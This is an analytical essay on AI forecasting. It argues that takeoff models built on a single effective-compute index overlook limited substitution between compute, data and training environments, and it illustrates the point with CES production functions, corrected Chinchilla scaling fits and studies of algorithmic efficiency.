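# Modeling AI capability as a production function of several inputs with limited substitution

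## Effective compute and production functions

A capability production function is a formula that relates the inputs to training an AI model, such as chips, data and algorithms, to the capability of the finished model. Forecasters use these formulas to estimate when AI systems will be able to do particular work. They also estimate takeoff speed, the time AI takes to go from automating a modest share of human work to automating all of it. Most published formulas have a single input, effective compute.

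### What effective compute measures

Compute here means the arithmetic that chips perform while training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Effective compute is that count multiplied by an efficiency factor for the training methods.

Suppose a lab trains its next model on 10 times as many chips as the last one, for the same number of days. Suppose its methods have also improved, so that reaching any given level of capability now takes a third as much compute. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 10 × 3 = 30. Calling this a 30-fold increase implies that the new model will be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on 30 times as many chips as the last model.

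Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains the idea in *The least understood driver of AI progress* with a graph of capability against training compute. For one set of methods, the graph is a rising line. A better method shifts the line to the left because the same capability takes less compute, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. The post's best guess is that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times. The range is very wide partly because outsiders often don't know how much compute went into a model.

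The efficiency factor in effective compute includes anything that lets a lab reach the same result with less compute, such as better algorithms and cleaner or better-chosen training data. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the gain. Forecasts based on effective compute therefore include data implicitly, and extrapolating the efficiency factor requires assuming that data will keep improving at its past pace.

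### The loop in existing takeoff models

The usual takeoff model is a feedback loop. More effective compute yields a more capable AI model, which can automate a larger share of tasks. Some of those tasks are part of AI research, so research speeds up and produces better training methods, which raise effective compute again. A separate formula, the research production function, describes how researchers, AI labor and experiment compute (compute spent on research runs) produce better algorithms.

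Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report included the first part of this loop. The forecasting group AI Futures Project summarises the method in *AI Futures Model* (2025), an account of its own model and its predecessors. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train the human brain, converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of extra compute, and estimated when the total would be enough. Her median was 2050.

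In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson added the feedback from automation and asked how many years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could readily automate 100%. His full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. A task counts as automated only if there are enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does it.

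The calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute needed to go from AI that can do a fifth of all tasks to AI that can do every task. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, though he thought anything from one order to eight was plausible. The speed is how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows. He wrote that effective compute as the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar, and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates.

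With human investment alone, Davidson got growth of about half an order of magnitude a year, which implies an eight-year takeoff. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks lengthened that to twelve years, and letting AI automate part of the research shortened it to five. Randomly sampling the uncertain parameters many times gave a median of about three years. In this framework, then, takeoff is fast mostly because of the feedback from AI automating research, and that feedback operates entirely through one number. One limitation Davidson lists is that he models software and compute as inputs but leaves out data and environments.

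Epoch AI put the same loop inside a model of the whole economy, *GATE* (2025). Its rule for automation is short enough to give in full. Let T be the effective compute that suffices to automate every task, and let C₀ be the level at which automation starts to spread. Between those two levels the automated share f is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

where f₀ is the share at the start and C is current effective compute. If T is four orders of magnitude above C₀, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another quarter of whatever remained at the start. Nothing else on the training side enters the formula. Epoch AI says openly that the model abstracts from the availability and quality of data.

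The AI Futures Model anchors the effective compute scale differently, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of the coding tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled human. AI Futures Project extrapolates that trend to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. The AI Futures Model represents research in more detail than its predecessors, with separate roles for coding, experiment compute and research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). It still reduces training to one number, effective compute, and assumes that progress in data stays proportional to progress in algorithms.

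Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, is uneasy about that assumption. He guesses that including data in the model would lengthen timelines a bit, at least where AI-generated data is hard to rely on. His median for the Automated Coder is mid-2032, compared with the model's late 2030. He cites possible data bottlenecks and undiscovered mistakes in the model as reasons for the later date.

AI Futures Project's later work still uses a single scale. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states the Automated Coder threshold as a level of either effective compute or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite benchmark score. The group tried three ways of locating that threshold and was surprised that they gave quite similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring about the date, but it is no evidence that one scale is enough, because all three methods provide inputs to the same model on the same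 scale.

Papers dated October and November 2026 have the same habit, although several of them drop effective compute and move a capability index directly. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, runs capability F from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. It moves according to

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

where K is the lab's compute, x the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) the boost that a model of capability F gives to research. With ε at one half, four times the research compute doubles the pace. The boost rises tenfold from one end of the scale to the other. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) use the same law of motion with the same calibration, under which the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

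*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates how efficiently AI can do research from how much of the research it can do, but a single level of technology drives both. The paper also uses "effective compute" to mean the research work that chips supply by running copies of an AI model, whereas the term usually concerns training. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests the research taste of AI systems against that of human experts, plots each system's result against its ECI score. Straight lines fit the results closely, but with one slope before GPT-5.2 and another after it.

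### Why modelers like one number

Part of the reason is that systems from different years are hard to compare, because models soon reach the top of any single benchmark. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* gives this as the motive for building the ECI, which combines at least four scores per model from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. The ECI measures the results of training, whereas effective compute measures the inputs, and takeoff models relate the two by assuming that more of one always means more of the other.

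A single number is also easy to project. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. A forecaster can extend that line to a chosen threshold and read off a date. Five inputs would need five projections and a rule for combining them, and hardly any public data exists for some of the five.

Another, more substantive defence is that scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's performance to the resources used in training, have predicted performance well from compute. *GATE* also claims that few factors predict performance as well as compute adjusted for software improvements. That may well be right about the past, but it would also appear right if data and environments had grown alongside compute. In that case, past results would be weak evidence about a period when data and environments fall behind.

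### Production functions and substitution

Economists have long had tools for cases where inputs don't grow in proportion. For a delivery firm with K vans and D drivers, the production function gives the number of parcels, Y, that the firm can deliver in a day. An equal-output curve joins all the combinations of vans and drivers that deliver the same number, such as 1,000 parcels. The firm could use a few vans that drivers share across shifts, or more vans and fewer drivers, who would waste less time on handovers.

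The slope of that curve is the marginal rate of substitution, the number of drivers that one more van can replace without reducing output. It falls as the firm adds vans. A firm with one van per driver gains little from another van, and a firm with three per driver gains almost nothing.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how gradually this happens. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that goes with a one percent change in the marginal rate of substitution, with output held constant. Suppose the firm moves along the curve until it has twice as many vans per driver. The number of drivers that an extra van replaces then falls by about 30% if σ is 2, and by 75% if σ is 0.5. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

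The most common formula with this property built in is the constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)D^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

K, D and Y are relative to their starting levels, so each begins at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, determines how much the first input matters at the start. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily the inputs can substitute for each other.

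As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a · D^(1−a), in which the inputs multiply. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, σ approaches 0 and the formula becomes the Leontief function, Y = min(K, D), in which the scarcer input alone determines output. When ρ = 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes and their contributions add.

The table shows what happens to output when the firm buys vans and hires nobody, with a equal to one half.

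| σ | ρ | Output with 10 times the vans | Output with 100 times the vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30.3 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 0 (Leontief) | −∞ | 1 | 1 |

In the first three rows, the firm can increase output without limit by buying vans alone. In the fourth row, output stays below 2 however many vans the firm buys. All five firms would look identical if vans and drivers had always grown in proportion, because ten times as many of both delivers ten times as many parcels in every row.

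Takeoff models already make assumptions about how inputs substitute for each other, usually without using the terms of production theory. Effective compute is the product of chips and efficiency, so ten times the efficiency makes up for having a tenth of the chips at any scale, which is the Cobb-Douglas pattern. *GATE* draws an equal-capability curve for training compute against the compute a model uses when it runs. In its worked example, a model trained on 10^30 FLOP and allowed 100 times the usual running compute counts as a model trained on 10^31 FLOP. This trade-off also follows the Cobb-Douglas pattern, but only for the first few orders of magnitude of extra running compute. Beyond that, only a larger training run increases capability.

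None of these models includes such a curve for compute against data, or for compute against environments. An environment is a task together with the software in which a model attempts it and a way to grade the attempt. Labs use environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by learning from its graded attempts. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), suspects that progress has been faster since 2024 because companies scaled up this kind of training, and he expects progress to slow as reinforcement learning becomes the larger part of training compute. The scaled-up systems he imagines automating nearly all AI research are trained on environments that are orders of magnitude more diverse, and people or AI systems would have to build those environments.

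Let K be compute, let D be the stock of environments, and measure Y on the scale of effective compute. Suppose a lab gets ten times the chips and no new environments. In a one-number model, Y rises by a full order of magnitude, a quarter of Davidson's distance from 20% to 100% automation. With illustrative values of σ = 0.5 and equal weights, Y rises by only about a quarter of an order of magnitude. The next tenfold increase in chips adds about a twenty-fifth of an order. How would automation dates and takeoff speed change if compute cannot make up for missing data or environments?

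## When one effective-compute number is enough

A one-number model can be exactly right even when compute can't make up for missing data or environments, depending on how the inputs move relative to one another. Economists studied this problem for goods and found several conditions under which many goods can be treated as one.

### Conditions for a single index

Weak separability lets a modeler merge some inputs and leave the others alone. According to Frondel and Schmidt (2008), in *Separability*, Masazo Sono introduced the idea in 1945 and Wassily Leontief in 1947, independently of each other, to deal with problems of aggregation. Let capability Y be a function F of training compute C, the quality of training methods M, and the number of environments R. Compute and methods are separable from environments if the rate at which one replaces the other is the same however many environments the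 lab has:

(∂F/∂C) / (∂F/∂M) does not depend on R

The function then has the form

Y = G(h(C, M), R)

where h is an index of compute and methods together. Effective compute is the special case h = M · C. In that case, a method that halves the compute bill for a lab with 1,000 environments also halves it for a lab with 100,000. This is plausible for a better way of starting up a pretraining run. It's doubtful for a better reinforcement-learning algorithm, which may be worth little to a lab that has few environments to use it on.

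Where the separability condition holds, chips and algorithms can be combined into effective compute, but the formula still includes R, so environments can't be left out.

To leave them out, a modeler needs something stronger, such as inputs in fixed proportions. If a lab always builds r environments per unit of compute, then R = rC, and with methods held constant

Y = F(C, rC) = φ(C)

If the ratio of compute to environments is constant, compute alone predicts capability, whatever the elasticity of substitution is. This also holds if the ratio varies, as long as each level of compute always goes with the same number of environments.

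Firms may keep inputs in fixed proportions because anything else wastes money. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, assume that a language model's quality is the smaller of two quantities, one that rises with the model's size and one that rises with the amount of training text. In their theory, a profit-maximizing firm always keeps the two equal, since any excess of one costs money without improving quality. The language model's size then determines the amount of text, so either number is enough to predict quality.

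John Hicks's composite-good theorem concerns prices instead of quantities. If the relative prices of several goods never change, total spending on them works as a single good. Let p_C be the price of a unit of compute and p_R the price of an environment. Total spending is S = p_C·C + p_R·R, and the best capability that a lab can buy is

V(S/p_C) = max F(C, R), subject to p_C·C + p_R·R = S

As long as p_R/p_C stays constant, the budget determines the best mix of inputs and therefore capability, even if that mix changes as the budget grows. But if a FLOP becomes ten times cheaper while the experts who write environments charge the same, a billion dollars buys a different mix, and a curve fitted to spending at the old prices no longer applies. The theorem also assumes that labs can buy as much of each input as they like at the going price, which may not be true of expert labor or unused text.

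### Compute as an index of model size and data

The best-studied AI example is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 language models. It predicts a model's loss L, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. D here is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added because the model and its training text are finite.

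Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. A lab with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, a one percent increase in parameters reduces loss by exactly as much as a one percent increase in tokens. Solving for N and D gives

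N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Putting these back into the law leaves a formula with only compute in it:

L = E + k·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

where k collects the constants. So two inputs have become one, and nothing in the derivation required them to be good substitutes. The result is Hicks's theorem in logarithms. One percent more parameters always costs the same compute as one percent more tokens, so the relative price of the two, in percentage terms, never changes.

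Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best ratio of training tokens to parameters in three ways, and two of the estimates were about 20 tokens per parameter. They used that ratio to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. But the law they fitted, with α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, implied about 70 tokens per parameter.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, worked out why. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors and positions of dots in a published graph, and refitted the law. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. The original paper also rounded β to 0.28, which changed the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Its error bars were too narrow, because intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

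The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, with standard errors of about 0.02 on the exponents. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods. With this fit, γ is about 0.18, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above E, provided the lab rebalances model size and data each time.

### What happens away from the optimal balance

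Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, including an improvement of more than 7% on MMLU, which tests knowledge across many subjects. Someone who knew only the compute budgets would have expected the two models to perform equally well.

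The table applies the corrected formula to these two models and to two hypothetical ones. The last column shows the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best balance of parameters and tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss above E | Compute for a balanced run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.157 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
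| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.182 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Gopher with 10 times the parameters | 2.8 trillion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^24 | 0.155 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla with a tenth of the parameters and 10 times the tokens | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.214 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

A balanced run would have matched Gopher with half the compute. The enlarged Gopher wastes even more. It uses over eight times as much compute as Chinchilla but reaches about the same loss, because the shortage of text accounts for most of the loss that remains.

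Real models resemble the last row more than they used to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers deliberately train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheap to run once it has users. This doesn't by itself ruin compute as an index. If α = β and a developer always uses r tokens per parameter, the law becomes

L = E + (A + B/r^α)·(C/6r)^(−α/2)

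for any r, good or bad. Loss still depends on compute alone, with the same exponent as on the optimal path and a worse constant. The trouble comes when r changes, because a curve that someone fitted at 20 tokens per parameter gives the wrong answer at 200. A forecaster can live with labs that overtrain their models, but not with labs that change how much they overtrain them.

### The elasticity between parameters and tokens

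The same law also gives an elasticity of substitution. Suppose first that α = β. Along an equal-loss curve, A/N^α + B/D^α stays constant. Raising that expression to the power −1/α gives

[A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−α)]^(−1/α) = constant

which is the CES formula with ρ = −α, apart from a rescaling of the weights. Since σ = 1/(1−ρ), it follows that

σ = 1/(1+α)

With an exponent of 0.35, σ is 0.74. Parameters and tokens are complements, but only mildly.

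With unequal exponents, σ varies from place to place. Write u = αA/N^α and v = βB/D^β, the marginal benefits of a percentage increase in parameters and in tokens. Moving along an equal-loss curve requires

u·d(ln N) + v·d(ln D) = 0

The marginal rate of substitution is the ratio of the two inputs' marginal products, (αA/βB)·D^(1+β)/N^(1+α), so its percentage change is

(1+β)·d(ln D) − (1+α)·d(ln N)

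Dividing the percentage change in D/N by this, and using the equal-loss condition to eliminate N, gives a formula that Hao and Merrill derive in a slightly different form:

σ = (u + v) / [(1+β)u + (1+α)v]

So 1/σ is a weighted average of 1+α and 1+β, and σ lies between 1/(1+α) and 1/(1+β). On the compute-optimal path, u equals v, which makes σ equal to 1/(1 + (α+β)/2).

Hoffmann and colleagues' original values give an elasticity σ between 0.75 and 0.78, with 0.76 on the optimal path. The corrected values give 0.73 to 0.74. The error changed the recommended amount of data more than threefold but hardly affected σ. Newer fits have changed it more. Hao and Merrill list exponents between 0.18 and 0.25 for three families of models from 2026. These exponents imply a σ of 0.81 to 0.83 on the optimal path.

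*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the analysis behind these numbers in various ways and confirmed its advice on balancing model size and data. The exact shape of the scaling law is less certain. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted more flexible curves to the Chinchilla data and cut the prediction error on held-out points almost in half. Researchers still widely use the original fitting procedure, though *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that its starting values are entirely rules of thumb.

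*Skaling* (2026) proposes raising the sum of the two penalty terms to an extra power. This changes how much a given improvement in size or data reduces loss, but not the shape of the equal-loss curves, so the formula for σ stays the same. The value of σ may still change because the exponents have to be estimated again.

This σ measures only how well a bigger model replaces more training text when both draw on the same compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that fresh text never runs out, so their law doesn't estimate how well compute could replace text that a lab doesn't have, and it doesn't cover environments.

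### Do better algorithms act like a fixed multiple of compute?

Effective compute also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If it does, the lines for the old and new methods are parallel on Epoch AI's graph of capability against compute. If the new line is steeper, the gap widens with scale, and no single number describes the improvement.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this with training runs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out where the gain came from.

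Researchers removed modern components one at a time from a small Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. For most components, it needed less than twice as much. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain in compute efficiency over an LSTM, the main type of language model before the Transformer, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

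In the other experiments, the researchers trained modern Transformers, "retro" Transformers without the improvements made after 2017, and LSTMs, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. For each kind of model, they fitted a power law in compute to the loss above an irreducible 1.9. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The two Transformers have nearly parallel lines, so a fixed multiplier describes the improvements between them quite well. The LSTM doesn't fit this pattern. Let g be the number of times more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with compute C. Setting their losses equal gives

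a·(gC)^(−0.067) = b·C^(−0.093), so g ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

where a and b are the fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 3.4 above the minimum and 29-fold at 2.5.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM. Moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and rebalancing parameters and tokens contributed a factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

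The gain from rebalancing also depends on scale. Before Chinchilla, the standard advice, from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), was to spend most additional compute on larger models. A lab that followed this advice moved further from the best balance as it scaled up. The paper's formula gives a gain from rebalancing of a factor of 3.7 for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 7 at 10^23. That formula uses the rounded Chinchilla constants that Besiroglu and colleagues found to fit badly. With the corrected constants I get smaller factors, about 2.4 and 4, but they still grow with scale.

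The measured rate of efficiency progress depends on which older method the researcher uses for comparison, which is a problem for anyone extrapolating efficiency trends. Suppose labs train the same kind of model on more compute every year, without inventing anything new. If that model is a Transformer with a mixture-of-experts design (which uses only part of the network for each token), its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. It doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold advantage there.

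The direction of these experiments' result seems credible to me only with qualifications. The lines clearly diverge at small scale, but the size of the gap at large scale is very uncertain.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. When they vary the difference between the exponents by 25% either way, keeping the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

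Epoch AI raises a different objection, that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains from scale can't explain this, but better data might. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and didn't study reinforcement learning.

On the other hand, they may have understated the effect by treating mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, although their estimates of its size differ widely. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

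This matters for takeoff models because they usually add the growth of software efficiency to the growth of compute, as Davidson's does. If part of the efficiency gain comes from using more compute, that part should disappear when compute stops growing. Forethought illustrates this with figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the actual path of compute, but only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. The doubling time is about 7 months in the first case and about 13 months in the second.

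A modeler can partly fix the index by making the efficiency factor depend on compute as well as on the date. At the least, an efficiency figure should state the performance level at which it was measured. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They add that a fuller account would allow for scale. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and the gain at the level of a current model could be much larger or smaller.

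### A test for the modeler

A modeler can check in an afternoon whether one number is enough. The check compares the ratios between inputs, such as tokens per parameter or environments per unit of compute, in the training runs behind the index and in the runs being forecast. If both sets of ratios change with compute in the same way, one number is enough. If they don't, the modeler needs the separate inputs, or at least an estimate of the error.

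The Chinchilla law shows how far the token-to-parameter ratio can drift from its optimum before much compute is wasted. With both exponents at 0.35, a ratio four times too high or too low wastes about 15% of the compute. Being off by a factor of 10 wastes about 36%, and by a factor of 100 about 81%. Small departures waste little because the loss curve is flat near its minimum. We can't assume the same tolerances for environments, because no comparable curve exists for them.

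The check would have caught a problem in 2021. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. The later Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, or 0.5 per parameter. It used 2.7 times as much training compute as GPT-3, but on the corrected Chinchilla fit, the improvement was equivalent to only a 1.5-fold increase in balanced compute.

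The forecast's compute levels also need checking, because an efficiency factor can change with scale even if the input ratios stay constant. The list of ratios must include inputs that hardly mattered when the index was fitted, such as reinforcement-learning compute relative to pretraining compute. If Kokotajlo is right that reinforcement learning is becoming the larger part of training, an index fitted mostly to pretraining runs fails the test.

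## Defining the inputs and avoiding double counting

To check the ratios between inputs, modelers have to count each input in a unit that stays consistent from year to year. They also have to decide which formula each input belongs in, because labs use chips and skilled people both to train models and to find better ways of training them.

### Two production functions

Cunningham and colleagues draw a diagram that joins two production functions, with an arrow from each input to whatever it helps produce.

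| Production function | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Algorithmic efficiency (A), training compute (T), data (D) | Capability of the trained model (Y) |
| Research | Researchers (L), experiment compute (E), inference compute (K), capability of existing models (Y), existing efficiency (A) | Rate at which A improves |

Inference compute here means the compute a lab uses to run AI models that help with research. Each function's output is an input to the other, which creates the feedback loop in takeoff models.

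Each arrow's strength is the percentage by which the output rises when one input rises by one percent and the others stay the same. Economists also call this an elasticity, but it involves only one input, unlike the elasticity of substitution. Cunningham and colleagues combine the strengths into a condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

Separating the uses of compute matters because most of a lab's compute isn't T. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs. If OpenAI had doubled its chips and put all the new ones into experiments, T would not have changed. A forecaster who used the lab's total compute as T would have predicted an immediate jump in capability, but the effect would have come later, through A.

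The same goes for people. An engineer who invents a better reinforcement-learning algorithm is part of L, while a lawyer who writes and grades legal tasks for a model adds to D, even though a company's accounts might list both as staff costs.

In this version of the diagram, no arrow leads into D, so the amount of data is set outside the model. Other models leave data out less visibly. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* defines software as every source of AI progress, including data, other than additional compute, but assumes that only cognitive labor and experiment compute drive software progress. This assumption is reasonable for filtering web text, because a researcher can try a filter, train a small model on the filtered text, and keep the filter if the model improves. It's much less reasonable for the lawyer's tasks, because a lab has to buy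 them.

### Units for each input

A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as 10,000 environments on a server. A flow is an amount per period, such as 500 new environments a month.

| Input | Unit | Stock or flow | Best available measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | FLOP | Flow (each run uses it up) | 6 × parameters × tokens processed, if the developer publishes both; otherwise outsiders' estimates |
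| Reinforcement-learning compute | FLOP | Flow (each run uses it up) | Developers' occasional disclosures, which should cover both the model's attempts and the updates to it |
| Text | Unique tokens | Stock | Size of the corpus without duplicates |
| Environments | Number of tasks at each level of difficulty | Stock | A count, with difficulty measured by a skilled person's time or a current model's success rate |
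| Expert labor | Hours in each field | Flow (hours turn into text and environments) | Payments to data suppliers, divided by the cost of an hour |

Public data on nearly all of these inputs is poor. Cunningham and colleagues found little data on training compute since 2024 and few estimates of what labs spend on data. Scaling laws for reinforcement learning are mostly unpublished.

The difference between stocks and flows affects forecasts when budgets stop growing. A lab that buys the same amount of compute every year can only repeat a training run of the same size. But a lab that builds 1,000 environments a year has 1,000 after the first year, 2,000 after the second and 3,000 after the third, so its stock grows by 100%, then 50%, then less each year. A model learns little from tasks it has come to solve every time, so a useful count of environments excludes them.

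The usual token count partly reflects compute, because it includes repeated passes over the same text. A model trained on one trillion tokens four times processes four trillion, and the formula for pretraining compute uses the four trillion figure. If a modeler also enters four trillion as the amount of data, extra passes raise both inputs, even though the lab has only used more compute. Counting only unique tokens avoids this, and unique tokens are also what a lab can run out of.

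Expert hours can also be double counted. If a chemist spends 50 hours building one environment, the capability production function should include the hours or the environment, but not both. The number of environments is the better input if that number is available. The hours then belong in a separate formula for how labs produce environments.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Counting tokens or environments still treats a spam page and a textbook page as equal. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides data needs into three kinds and credits the division to Herbie Bradley.

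Quantity means more data of a kind the lab already has, such as more Wikipedia articles or more coding environments of the same difficulty. Quality means data that teaches the same skills at a higher level, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard math problems or harder coding environments. Coverage means data about skills missing from the existing data, such as operating factory machines. If a lab has thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one, a recording of an expert building one would add coverage.

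Effective data combines the quantity and quality of training data in one number. Let D be the number of tokens in a corpus and q the number of ordinary tokens that each one is worth for training. Effective data is then qD, much as effective compute is efficiency times FLOP. Suppose a filter removes half of a corpus, and the model then does as well as it would have with twice the original amount of unfiltered data. D has halved and effective data has doubled, so q has risen fourfold, but a forecaster who counted only tokens would conclude that the lab had less data.

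Coverage doesn't fit into this product, because no number of extra coding environments will teach a model how a factory machine works. A modeler needs a separate D for each area of work, or at least for each group of areas where skills transfer well from one to another. Even a forecast limited to automating AI research may need two kinds of D, because, as Forethought points out, the field has abundant code but much less data that demonstrates good research taste.

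### What measured efficiency contains

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They estimate how much capability would have risen from training compute alone and attribute the rest of the rise to efficiency. Economists measure a country's productivity in the same way and call the unexplained part the Solow residual. The residual includes the effect of any input that isn't measured separately, so if compute is the only measured input, gains from better data are counted as gains from better algorithms.

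Most estimates of the residual range from about 3 to 10 times a year. In Epoch AI's review, the lowest central estimate is threefold, from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of pretraining, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. A 2025 study also led by Ho gives sixfold as its main result, and a 2025 estimate by Scher has a median of 16-fold. Epoch AI's own guess of tenfold covers all of training, including reinforcement learning. Sources also differ in how they describe the estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Epoch AI lists it as threefold and mostly about pretraining, whereas Cunningham and colleagues list it as 3.5-fold for the entire training process.

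Some of this spread probably comes from how researchers measure capability. Ho's 2024 estimate is based on how well models predict text, while several of the higher estimates use benchmark scores. A lab can collect training data that resembles benchmark questions, which should raise benchmark scores much more than it improves the prediction of ordinary text. If so, the higher estimates include more progress from better data than the lower ones do.

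Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example compares Qwen3, an open model from 2025, with Llama 2, from 2023. Qwen3 performs vastly better, though he describes their architecture and training setup as practically identical. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks measure. He suspects that Llama 2, which learned mostly from random web pages, would beat Qwen3 on material nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

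The example is suggestive, but it mixes quantity with quality, and Millidge admits he has no detailed evidence. He also lists real algorithmic advances, especially the methods that made reinforcement learning work on language models, and thinks algorithms may have begun to contribute more. He proposed a cleaner test that would train an old and a new architecture each on an old and a new dataset, with compute fixed, to see where the gains come from.

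Epoch AI finds his argument plausible partly because a tenfold annual gain in training efficiency is hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make the later model's training about a million times as efficient, and their algorithms don't look different enough to explain that. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, could explain part of the gap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which accounts for some of the apparent efficiency.

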